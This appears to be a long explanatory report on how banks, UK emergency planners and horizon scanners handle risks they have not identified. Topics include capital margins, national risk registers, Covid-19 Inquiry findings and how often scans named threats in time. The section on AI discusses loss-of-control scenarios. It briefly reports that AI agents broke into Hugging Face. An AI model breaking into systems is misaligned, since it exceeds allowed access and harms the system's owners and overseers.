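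The method requires many more judgements than applying a single margin ratio. Analysts must estimate total risk or completeness for every part of the system where they add a branch, and they often have less history for a subsystem than for a whole rocket. Everett and Dezfuli argue that anyone who suspects unknown causes must already have some belief about the total risk. But an engineer can reasonably suspect that a list of causes is incomplete without knowing whether it covers 20% or 80% of the risk, and in this example choosing one figure over the other changes the engine's estimated risk by a factor of four.

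## Capital add-ons for errors in bank risk models

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which gives them a reason to prefer models that produce low risk estimates. Even an honest bank can underestimate the capital it needs. If its analysts build five equally good models and it adopts the one that gives the lowest requirement, that model is the most likely of the five to give too low a figure. Supervisors therefore make banks add to their own estimates, just as analysts following NASA's handbook add to a calculated accident risk.

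Most of the add-ons work through risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 30% counts as €30, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €2.40.

### The margin of conservatism

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes the EU's detailed rules for models of loan losses. Its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) cover how banks estimate the probability that a borrower defaults within a year (PD) and the share of the loan that the bank then loses (loss given default, or LGD).

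A bank first lists the known faults in its data and methods and corrects what it can. These corrections may move the estimate up or down, and the corrected estimate is the best estimate. The bank then adds a margin of conservatism for the uncertainty that remains.

| Category | What it covers | Examples | Smallest margin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Faults in data or method | Missing default dates, outdated ratings | Zero |
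| B | Changed conditions | Looser lending standards, a new bankruptcy law | Zero |
| C | General estimation error | The element of chance in any average from a limited sample | More than zero |

The final margin is the sum of the three. The EBA accepts that they are not independent, but it chose simple addition to keep methods consistent across banks.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of mortgages, and an average of 1% of its borrowers defaulted each year over the past decade. The threshold at which a late payer counts as being in default has since changed. The bank kept only monthly records of arrears, so it cannot recount the old defaults exactly. The case is similar to an example in the guidelines, but the figures are invented.

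| Step | Change, in percentage points | Default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | | 1.00% |
| Correction for the new threshold | +0.10 | 1.10% (best estimate) |
| A: the monthly records may hide some defaults | +0.05 | 1.15% |
| B: the bank loosened its lending standards last year | +0.08 | 1.23% |
| C: general estimation error | +0.12 | 1.35% |

The last margin comes from the yearly default rates, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Dividing that by √10, for the ten years of data, gives a standard error of 0.095 points, and multiplying by 1.28 gives a one-sided 90% margin. The guidelines let the bank choose the method. This method treats the ten years as independent, but bad years tend to come together, so it probably understates the error.

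The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that sets bank standards, has a formula that turns the default probability into capital. For mortgages it is:

Capital per euro lent = LGD × [Φ((z + 3.09 × √0.15) ÷ √0.85) − PD]

Here Φ is the bell-curve probability that insurers use in the truncated-distribution method, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the PD. The Φ term is the default rate in a year so bad that it should occur only once in 1,000 years. The formula subtracts the PD because the bank's provisions should already cover expected losses. If the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan, it needs about €214 million of capital at the best estimate and €244 million with the margins.

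The 0.15 in the formula measures how strongly borrowers default together. Supervisors set it, and the margin does not change it. If an unlisted cause made borrowers more likely to default together, and the right value was 0.25, the bank would need about €415 million of capital. The margins add €30 million for faults the bank knew about, but they do not account for this gap, which is more than five times as large.

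### Risks missing from trading models

Banks use value-at-risk (VaR) to measure the risk of the assets they trade. VaR is typically the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. Banks estimate it from past movements in a list of risk factors, such as interest rates and share prices, so it leaves out the risk from any factor not on the list.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires firms to identify the risks that their models capture badly and to hold extra capital against them. It calls this framework "risks not in VaR". The framework covers missing or rarely traded risk factors and, according to the PRA, events that could harm the business.

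The end of a currency peg is one such event. From September 2011 Switzerland's central bank stopped the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and a model fitted to the calm years that followed would have shown little exchange-rate risk. On 15 January 2015 the central bank removed the limit, and the franc rose by about 20% in a day. A firm that had listed this possibility could have run a stress test, found a loss of, say, £4 million and held that much capital. If a second factor missing from the model could cost £3 million, the firm would hold £7 million, because the PRA does not let firms offset these risks against each other. Like the scenario meetings that Lloyd's recommended, this method covers only events that somebody has thought of.

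Newer Basel rules rely less on imagination. A bank may model a risk factor only if it can show enough real prices for it. It needs either 100 in the past year, or 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. A factor that fails this test gets a separate charge based on a stress scenario. For most such factors, the total charge is:

√((0.6 × sum of the charges)² + 0.64 × sum of the squared charges)

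Two charges of £10 million therefore come to £16.5 million, on the assumption that the two worst cases would not fully coincide. Of all the add-ons, this comes closest to a charge for ignorance, because a shortage of data triggers it even if nobody has found an error. But a factor that is not on the list cannot trigger it, because nobody can count that factor's prices.

When an asset has no market price, a bank books the value its model gives. EU and UK rules require larger trading banks to compare that value with the results of other plausible models and find a "prudent value", a price they are 90% confident of getting. If a bank books a complex derivative at £97 million and its prudent value is £91 million, the bank normally deducts half of the £6 million gap from its capital. The rules halve the gap because a bank's many models are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. However,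 in 2007 models across the industry all overvalued securities backed by American mortgages.

### Limits that do not depend on finding the fault

Two further limits apply even if nobody has found a fault in a model. The output floor stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under a standard calculation that uses weights set by regulators. The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. It requires core capital, mostly shareholders' money, of at least 3% of nearly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised to lend.

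For example, a bank with €140 billion of such exposures might have risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard calculation and €60 billion under its own models. Minimum core capital is 6% of risk-weighted assets.

| Rule | Calculation | Core capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own models | 6% × €60 billion | €3.60 billion |
| Output floor | 6% × 72.5% × €100 billion | €4.35 billion |
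| Leverage ratio | 3% × €140 billion | €4.20 billion |

The bank needs €4.35 billion of capital, however badly its models understate the risk. If supervisors demanded margins of conservatism that raised the modelled figure by 20%, to €72 billion, the bank would still be at the floor, so the margins would add no capital.

The floor still depends on regulators choosing sensible weights. EU rules let banks give Greek government bonds a weight of zero, so a floor of 72.5% of that weight would also be zero. In 2012 private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value. A 3% leverage ratio would have required €3 of capital for every €100 of bonds, which is far less than the loss but does not depend on a judgment of how risky the bonds are.

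A high enough leverage ratio could replace every other rule. In a discussion paper on simplifying the rules, the EBA (2026) considers the extreme case, in which banks fund each euro they lend with a euro of equity. It also cites a proposal by Thomas Hoenig, a former American regulator, for a ratio of 10%. The EBA objects that too much capital would hinder lending, and that rules that ignore risk encourage banks to take more risk. If a safe mortgage and a risky business loan require the same capital, the bank usually earns more on the risky loan.

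### The rules in 2026

| | Own models for loan losses | Output floor | Minimum leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed with approval | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | 3% |
| UK | Allowed with approval | Due to start at 60% in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 | 3.25%, not counting deposits at central banks |
| US | The largest banks calculate both ways | In effect 100% | 3% for large banks, plus a buffer for the biggest |

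The American floor is in effect 100% because the largest banks must use whichever of the two calculations requires more capital (the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*). In March 2026 American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk (Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). Banks could still model market risk, but only with approval and one trading desk at a time (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026)). The comment period closed on 18 June. Standard weights would prevent banks from choosing models that understate their risk, but an error in a weight would affect every bank at once.

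The charge for thinly traded risk factors will take effect later. The EU has postponed its new market-risk rules to January 2027, and Britain plans to start the part on internal models a year after that. Britain will then rename its own add-on "risks not in models", according to the PRA's *Appendix* (2023).

American regulators have also loosened their guidance on how banks manage their models. In 2011 they told banks to have independent staff challenge each model, and warned that a cautious adjustment may not be cautious, because an extreme value from the wrong probability distribution can still be too low. They withdrew that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and "does not set forth enforceable standards", according to one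 regulator quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The consultancy KPMG notes in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The new guidance does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It covers other AI models, such as those that score loan applications. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including the types the guidance excludes.

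### Evidence from the crisis and from shared portfolios

When the financial crisis began in 2007, international rules already required banks to include a margin of conservatism in their loan models, but did not specify how to calculate it. Trading models had fewer add-ons than they do now. The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. Its risk measures had shown almost no risk in the top-rated securities, largely because of their credit ratings and history of stable prices.

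The British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval to use its own risk models in June 2007. The models lowered its capital requirement, and in July the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock could no longer borrow from the money markets it had relied on, a risk that a model of mortgage defaults does not cover. Its assets were nearly 60 times its common equity. A 3% minimum leverage ratio limits assets to about 33 times core capital, so it would have constrained the bank without anyone having to predict how it would fail, although more capital might not have stopped the run.

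Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England reported in 2012 that, among about 100 large banks, leverage before the crisis predicted failure better than risk-weighted capital did. This is good evidence for a simple limit alongside the models. But it comes from one crisis and a time when many of those banks faced no leverage rule, so they had no reason to arrange their business around one.

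The clearest evidence that modelled figures are unreliable comes from exercises in which supervisors gave different banks the same portfolio. In 2013 the Basel Committee published results for 15 banks that had modelled the same trading positions. For the most diversified portfolio, their capital requirements ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. In a second exercise, 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. The Committee calculated that differences in their assessments could move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%.

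European banks' estimates of default probability vary less than they did a few years ago, but their estimates of loss given default show no clear trend, according to the EBA's latest benchmarking exercise (EBA, 2026). Differences in market-risk results are stable and fairly small, according to an EBA release carried by Hungary's central bank (MNB, 2026). Even if banks' estimates agree, they could all have missed the same cause of loss.

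The benchmarking also found that the margin of conservatism explains part of the remaining variation. In its discussion paper, the EBA attributes this to the wide range of methods that banks use for category C. The EBA introduced the margin partly to make banks' figures comparable, but it has also created some differences between them.

### The banks' objection

Banks accept some margin but object to its size and to how it combines with other rules. When the EBA consulted on the guidelines, the IIF (2017), a global association of financial firms, wanted the categories to serve as a checklist, with margins of zero allowed. The final text allows a zero margin for categories A and B but not for C. Three British lenders' associations, the BBA, BSA and CML, opposed the detailed calculation of margins.

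The dispute is sharpest over borrowers who rarely default, such as governments and large companies. Suppose a bank has made 500 one-year loans to them without a default. If the true default rate were 0.46%, the bank would have a 10% chance of seeing no defaults, so a margin set at 90% confidence would put the estimate at 0.46%. For a bank with 5,000 such loans and no defaults, the estimate would be 0.046%, a tenth as high for the same kind of borrower.

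The first bank's model may be just as good as the second's. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for large banks, argues in *EBA DP 2026/01* (2026) that scarce data "is not, in itself, evidence of model deficiency", and that mechanical margins can hide real differences between borrowers. AFME gives the example of a simple option suggested by the EBA, which assumes that a borrower will draw at least 100% of an unused credit line before defaulting. With a margin on top, the unused line could need more capital than a loan of the same size that the bank has already paid out.

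The European Banking Federation, another trade body, adds that cautious assumptions pile up. A bank may estimate losses for a recession, add a margin and then have to meet a floor, though all three partly cover the same uncertainty. It also fears that supervisors will treat optional simple methods as new minimums.

EU law requires banks with less data to be more conservative. That is reasonable, because 500 loans without a default are weak evidence of safety, however good the bank's model is. The guidelines also let banks use best estimates internally, so the margin need not distort loan pricing. Banks that repair their data can remove the margins for categories A and B, which rewards them for improving their models. But the EBA concedes that category C can give "counterintuitive or overly conservative results" where defaults are rare. It is considering a more standard method for C and an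 optional simple one for A and B.

### Causes with no record

The margin of conservatism covers known weaknesses, and banks want to keep it limited to those. In its comments on climate and other environmental risks, the EBF says that category B should reflect only effects that a bank can already observe among its borrowers, and that long-term scenarios belong in stress tests. It acknowledges that these risks mostly appear irrelevant when banks test them against past defaults, because floods are rare and the costs of moving away from fossil fuels are still growing. The guidelines are a little broader, since they include expected changes, especially those that follow from decisions already taken. Neither approach would add anything for a cause that nobody has identified, whereas insurers at least have to consider a load for events not in their data.

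The extra capital can still cover a loss that the risk models left out, but some banks fail mainly for reasons other than a shortage of capital. Credit Suisse ended 2022 with core equity of 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. But customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last three months of that year, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over the bank and guaranteed part of the possible losses.

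## How national risk registers plan for threats they do not list

To decide what people, equipment and plans they need for national emergencies, governments usually start from a list of plausible disasters. Britain has published such a list, the National Risk Register, since 2008. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) acknowledges that no assessment can identify every possible risk. Officials therefore also plan for effects that many disasters share, and they include some deliberately vague entries.

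### How a risk gets onto the register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, has 95 entries. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) divides them into 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios appear to be extra versions of a listed risk, such as river flooding alongside coastal flooding.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* lists seven new risks. They include interference in elections and other democratic processes, cyber-attacks on water and police systems, and a general "digital resilience failure". Officials added the last after a faulty software update caused a global IT outage in July 2024. They removed the risk of losing Russian gas supplies because Britain now depends on them less.

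The public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) released the guidance that departments followed in 2019. That guidance and the later registers show how the procedure works.

1. A government department proposes a risk and supplies evidence for it. In 2019 a steering group of officials then considered whether the risk had consequences that no listed risk had, or was much more likely than a listed risk with similar ones.
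2. The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version it considers plausible after leaving out highly unlikely extremes.
3. It estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious threats such as terrorism, which can change faster.
4. It scores the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations.
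5. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the scenario and the scores.

The scales rise steeply, as these examples from the 2025 edition show.

| Score | Chance of happening in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
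| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released an extract from the classified assessment. One scenario in it describes an outbreak of a disease that may be previously unknown. Travellers bring up to 10 cases into the country, up to 2,000 people fall ill and a quarter of them die. If 2,000 people fell ill, that would be 500 deaths, which scores 4 for deaths on the 2025 scale. If the outbreak escaped control, it would come under a separate entry for pandemics.

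On these scales, a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths, 5, as one that kills 800,000. Malicious threats also look less likely than they are when officials plot them beside other risks, because their likelihood is assessed over two years rather than five. An attack with a 5% chance of happening in two years has about a 12% chance in five, if the threat stays constant.

### Planning for effects, whatever the cause

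A flood, a cyber-attack and an explosion can all cut off a hospital's electricity, and a generator helps in each case. Officials use the listed scenarios to find effects that recur, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. They then maintain general capabilities to deal with these effects, including national stockpiles and expert response teams.

Suppose a listed flood would leave 60,000 people in need of shelter, a chemical leak 5,000 and a large fire 2,000. If planners prepare for the flood, they can also shelter 40,000 people after a disaster that nobody listed, but not 200,000. Their capacity to respond to an unlisted hazard therefore depends on which hazards are listed.

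This is why the steering group could sensibly leave out a risk that resembled a more likely one. A second type of disaster that would also leave 60,000 people homeless would not change how much shelter the country needed, but it would raise the chance of needing it. The likelihoods in the register therefore do not add up to Britain's total risk.

General plans can also become too vague to be useful. *Module 1*, the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes how the Welsh government's 2019 corporate risk register covered every kind of civil emergency with the phrase "disruption event". The register did not mention pandemic influenza or any measures against it. Andrew Goodall, a senior Welsh official, later admitted that the entries were too general and had probably given false reassurance.

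Northern Ireland's health department had the opposite problem. Its 2018–19 register warned clearly that poor planning might leave the health service unable to respond to any emergency. The department did too little about the warning and told the inquiry that it lacked the resources.

### Disease X, a placeholder with a probability

"Disease X" is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. The 2026 register rates its impact as catastrophic and puts the chance of it happening within five years at 5% to 25%, or roughly 1% to 6% a year.

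Past pandemics suggest that this range is reasonable. Hallett lists six respiratory pandemics since 1900, from the 1918 influenza to Covid-19. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 21%. Only two killed more than 100,000 people in Britain, which gives about an 8% chance of another on that scale in five years. Two events are a tiny sample, but most unlisted hazards have even less history.

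The placeholder still rests on assumptions about the disease. Officials assume that up to half the population will develop symptoms, the same share as in their old influenza scenario. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office said it based the scenario on a respiratory disease because of the pandemics since 1900. It said the government was also planning for diseases that spread through blood or sex, by touch, through food and water, or by insects. The preparations therefore depend less on one guess, since a new pathogen would probably spread by at least one of these routes.

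### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Before Covid-19, the risk assessment had two scenarios for new human diseases. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was a small outbreak of some other disease.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

British planners had considered an influenza outbreak as deadly as Covid-19, but not an outbreak of another disease on that scale. By June 2023, official figures linked more than 225,000 British deaths to Covid-19. That was about a quarter of the deaths planners had assumed in 2019 for influenza, but over 1,100 times the number they had assumed for a disease other than influenza.

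The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, none of them in Britain. The department's expert committee had warned that it could not estimate how likely or severe a new disease would be. The department used the SARS figures anyway, which encouraged planners to assume that a disease other than influenza would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

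Hallett identified five flaws in the way Britain assessed risk.

| Flaw | What it meant for a pandemic |
|---|---|
| Reliance on a single scenario | Planners prepared for influenza and neglected other diseases |
| A focus on coping with the disease | They treated mass illness as inevitable and did not plan to stop its spread |
| Too little attention to knock-on effects | They missed the damage that the response itself could cause |
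| Neglect of long-term risks and vulnerable people | They overlooked how poverty and poor health would make the effects worse |
| A weak link between assessment and strategy | They did not build the capacity to test people, trace their contacts and isolate cases |

She says a coronavirus pandemic could have been foreseen. SARS had shown that a coronavirus could spread between countries and kill. Another coronavirus, MERS, appeared in 2012 and caused a large outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. She accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat and that planners were right to put it first, but says they were wrong to exclude nearly everything else. Covid-19 was caused by a previously unknown virus from a family that experts already worried about, so coronavirus pandemics were an underappreciated hazard, in the terms used for other trades.

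The government's defence is that a plan for influenza should overlap considerably with a plan for any airborne disease. This is partly true, since both can fill hospitals and keep staff at home, but diseases with similar effects may need different countermeasures. Planners can use one scenario for both if they ask only how many people will fall ill, whereas asking what would slow each disease might have revealed that Britain had no large-scale system for testing and tracing. The government had only one pandemic strategy, from 2011, and virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

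Hallett also doubts that some of the promised plans existed. Assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, but the government never provided one.

### What the government changed

By 2023 the UK government had replaced the influenza scenario with one for any respiratory pandemic. It now updates individual risks when new evidence appears instead of waiting for a full review. It has also published a pandemic strategy with about £1 billion of funding and held Exercise Pegasus, the country's largest civilian emergency exercise, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026).

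The UK government did not accept all of Hallett's recommendations. It kept the system in which one department leads on each kind of emergency, which she wanted to abolish because a pandemic affects nearly every department. She also recommended relying less on reasonable worst-case scenarios and considering a wider range for each risk. The government agreed to use more varied scenarios, but the 2026 guide still presents the reasonable worst case as the basis for planning. The guide's chart includes only one scenario for a pandemic, compared with three for flooding and four for animal disease.

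### Why planners leave out the extremes

A risk assessment that leaves out very unlikely versions of a hazard can miss most of the expected harm. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10,000 people and a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing 60 million. The milder version causes an average of 100 deaths a year and the extreme version 300. A planner who plans only for the milder version ignores three-quarters of the expected deaths.

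The 2019 guidance would have excluded the extreme version even if a department had proposed it as a separate risk, because it generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. In one place it gave this threshold as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. A department that relied on the percentage would have kept risks a hundred times less likely than intended.

A risk could also be left off the list because there was too little evidence to assess it. Officials put such risks "under review" alongside those they considered too unlikely or too minor. This is a serious limitation for new hazards, which may be likely even when there is little evidence about them.

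There is a good case for limiting how extreme a register's scenarios can be. No country can afford hospitals for every imaginable catastrophe, and estimates of the most extreme events have the least evidence behind them. Departments also need a common standard, because one department's score for the worst flood it can imagine can't be usefully compared with another's score for an ordinary heatwave.

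People may also mistake an extreme scenario for a forecast. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, reported unease that even reasonable worst cases could be misread this way. The pandemic's official British death toll was 457.

Hallett shares Hine's concern, but she proposes writing several scenarios for each risk, including some beyond the reasonable worst case. This seems the better answer, because planners can study an extreme case without paying for full protection against it, and they may find that their general capabilities would fail in a way the milder case did not reveal.

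### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the UK's national risk register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023). Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned". He presented the 2026 edition to Parliament as a minister.

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. The national risk register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Officials assess chronic risks separately because they think likelihood and impact scores work less well for such risks. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change and antibiotic resistance.

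In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to the chronic risks analysis and to a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but did not say that the next national register would include such scenarios. The department's register does include them, but Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for them.

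The July edition seems to have kept this arrangement. The guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, and none of the additions the government named is a loss-of-control scenario. Departments must now show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse, so AI affects the listed risks indirectly. The guide's example is AI making cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch.

The chronic label suits gradual harms such as misinformation. It fits a sudden loss of control poorly, because that would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. In the month the new register came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a distinct event that needed an urgent response, though it was not a national emergency.

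It makes sense for the department with the most AI specialists to write these scenarios. But emergency planners use the national assessment to decide which general capabilities they need, so a scenario that stays in another department's register may not influence what they prepare. In October 2026 the government announced it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported. This suggests that ministers have begun to see AI as a matter for emergency planning too.

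### An American assessment of the extremes

The United States separately assesses the kind of disaster that Britain's method tends to leave out. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to look 30 years ahead and assess risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The research institute RAND carried out the first assessment, published in 2024, which covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change.

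An American planner can therefore consider an AI catastrophe alongside a nuclear war, without first showing that it has a particular chance of happening within five years. The estimates are necessarily less certain, and the list of six catastrophes can be incomplete. The act partly allows for omissions by requiring FEMA to plan how it would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Food and clean water would be useful after most of the six, and after many unlisted disasters. But the act requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is a long time to rely on one view of AI.

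## How often official horizon scanning has named a new threat in time

Officials can put a threat on a risk register only after somebody has noticed it. Many governments therefore pay for horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of new threats or developments. They have rarely checked how many warnings came true or which threats the scanners missed. The best evidence comes from conservation, where scientists reviewed two scans about ten years later.

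### How a scan works

Conservation scientists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes how the latest one worked.

1. The 26 panel members looked for little-known issues and consulted about 700 other people. Each member submitted two to five issues, which made 96 in all.
2. The organisers removed six issues that were outside the scan's scope and merged duplicates, which left 88. Members privately scored each one from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its possible impact over the next five to ten years.
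3. The organisers cut the list to 35, mainly by score. They also dropped most issues that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of. Members then researched four or five issues that they had not submitted themselves.
4. The panel debated the 35 issues at a workshop, scored them again and published the top 15.

Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the result. The novelty rule removes large but familiar threats, so the final 15 are not a ranking of the biggest dangers.

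A government scan also has to pass each warning to somebody who can act on it. Health services do this most clearly. In England, a research centre called the Innovation Observatory scans for new treatments and submits them to NICE, which advises the health service on which ones to use. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* tracks what happened to the topics the Observatory submitted between April 2017 and October 2021. A warning about a new kind of threat often has no such recipient, because no department is yet responsible for that threat.

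To judge a scan, an evaluator has to count the hits (named threats that arrived), the false alarms (named threats that did not) and the misses (threats that arrived but had not been named). Hits alone are weak evidence that a scan works, because a scanner can get more of them by naming more threats. The evaluator also needs to know how much time each warning gave and whether anyone used it.

### Two scans, ten years later

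In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues from the 2009 conservation scan. They judged that five had large effects, six had moderate effects, one had a small effect and three had not emerged. The five with large effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to monitor the environment. Some of these are opportunities, so the tally measures more than how well the panel foresaw threats.

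The scan was early for its audience, since 77% of the conservation organisations surveyed the following year had not heard of microplastics as an issue. But marine scientists had used the word in its current sense since 2004, so the panel was spreading a warning that specialists already understood. Spreading such warnings helps more with underappreciated hazards than with unknown ones.

The review has two weaknesses. William Sutherland led both the scan and the review. The reviewers also looked only at the 15 issues on the list, so they did not count issues the scan had missed.

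A scan of invasive species in Great Britain provides better evidence. In 2013 experts considered 591 foreign species not yet established there. They listed 92 that they thought likely to arrive, establish themselves and harm wildlife within ten years. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach in predicting invasive non-native*, checked which had arrived by the end of 2022.

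| Rank on the 2013 list | Species listed | Arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11 to 20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21 to 30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31 to 92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| Total | 92 | 31 | 34% |

The experts were very good at picking the top ten, but their ranking was much less informative below that. Some of the hits were also fairly easy to predict, because people had already recorded 19 of the 31 species in Britain before 2013, although none of them had become established. The count includes escaped pets, such as raccoons and a skunk, and a lionfish that was seen but not caught. Only nine of the 31 have become established, and the authorities have eradicated another three.

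Another 112 foreign species that were not on the list arrived. Most are probably harmless, and the experts had not tried to predict harmless species. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 might do harm and were unsure about another 22. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often the experts missed a harmful species.

| Arrivals counted | Listed | Missed | Miss rate |
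|---|---|---|---|
| Species that may do harm | 31 | 24 | 44% |
| The same, plus the uncertain ones | 31 | 46 | 60% |
| All foreign species | 31 | 112 | 78% |

The first two rates are fairer, but they still depend on judgements of harm that Peyton and colleagues made with information the experts lacked in 2013. The total may also rise, because people can take years to notice a new species. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified one until 2022.

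Peyton and colleagues do not say how many of the 112 species were among the 499 that the experts had considered and left off the list. Those would be underappreciated hazards rather than unknown ones, because the experts had thought of them. Without that number, the figures cannot show how often the scan missed a threat because nobody had thought of it.

Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, argues that such lists are not true horizon scanning, which looks further ahead for emerging issues and does not try to predict particular species. Hulme also faults the lists because experts usually draw them up from databases of species already known to be invasive elsewhere. More than half of the alien species recorded worldwide since 1950 had no earlier record of settling in a new region. Peyton and colleagues cite a lower share, a quarter, for invasive species. On either figure, a scan that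 relies on past invaders will miss many new ones.

National emergencies are harder to predict than invasive species. Foreign species arrive in Britain more than ten times a year, most have a history in nearby countries, and it is usually clear whether one has arrived. National emergencies are rare and loosely defined, and some involve enemies who change their plans. A 34% hit rate for species is therefore weak evidence of the hit rate for national threats, and a miss rate of 44% to 60% is more likely to understate the share of national threats missed than to overstate it.

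### Warnings that came too late, and one that helped

The quagga mussel, a small freshwater shellfish that clogs pipes, was first on the 2013 list. Hulme notes that it was found in Britain five months after the list was published. That counts as a correct prediction, but five months is very little time to keep the mussel out of a country's rivers. A similar European scan named the red imported fire ant as a high risk, but the ant was already established in Sicily by the time the results came out.

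The yellow-legged hornet, which kills honeybees, is the best example of a warning that people used. Britain's official body for invasive species drew on the 2013 list to set up an alert system for the public, and sent out teams that destroyed 109 nests between 2016 and 2023. The hornet did not establish itself in Britain over that period. This success was not due to the scan alone, since the hornet had been spreading through France since 2004 and beekeepers already feared it.

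Automated scans have a mixed record too. An Australian government system once picked up a report of a herpes virus in oysters on a British farm, which had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Australia then began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. But according to Hulme, the system later fell out of use because it was expensive and seldom succeeded.

### Government foresight in Britain, the United States and Singapore

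Britain's government has scanned for future risks for more than 20 years, but the work has been scattered across departments. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, which compares foresight in four countries, cites an assessment that the government had "no comprehensive understanding" of future risks. One central scanning project lasted only about two years, plus a year for evaluation. The paper also criticises British officials for relying so heavily on firm evidence that they struggle to identify unknown hazards. The first signs of a new threat are weak, but a department that acted on every weak sign would waste most of its money.

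The US National Intelligence Council, which advises the country's intelligence chief, published seven *Global Trends* reports between 1997 and 2021, each looking about 15 or 20 years ahead. The 2008 edition described a new respiratory disease that could cause a pandemic by 2025. It said the outbreak might begin in a crowded part of China or South-East Asia, and it named the SARS coronavirus as a possible cause, alongside influenza.

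Covid-19 fitted the 2008 report's description 11 years later, but the government had not prepared well for it. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials handed out about 85 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles, from the national stockpile and never fully replaced them. In early March 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million usable masks, and the health department estimated that a year-long pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The report gave no probability and did not make any department responsible for acting, so officials could easily agree with it and do nothing.

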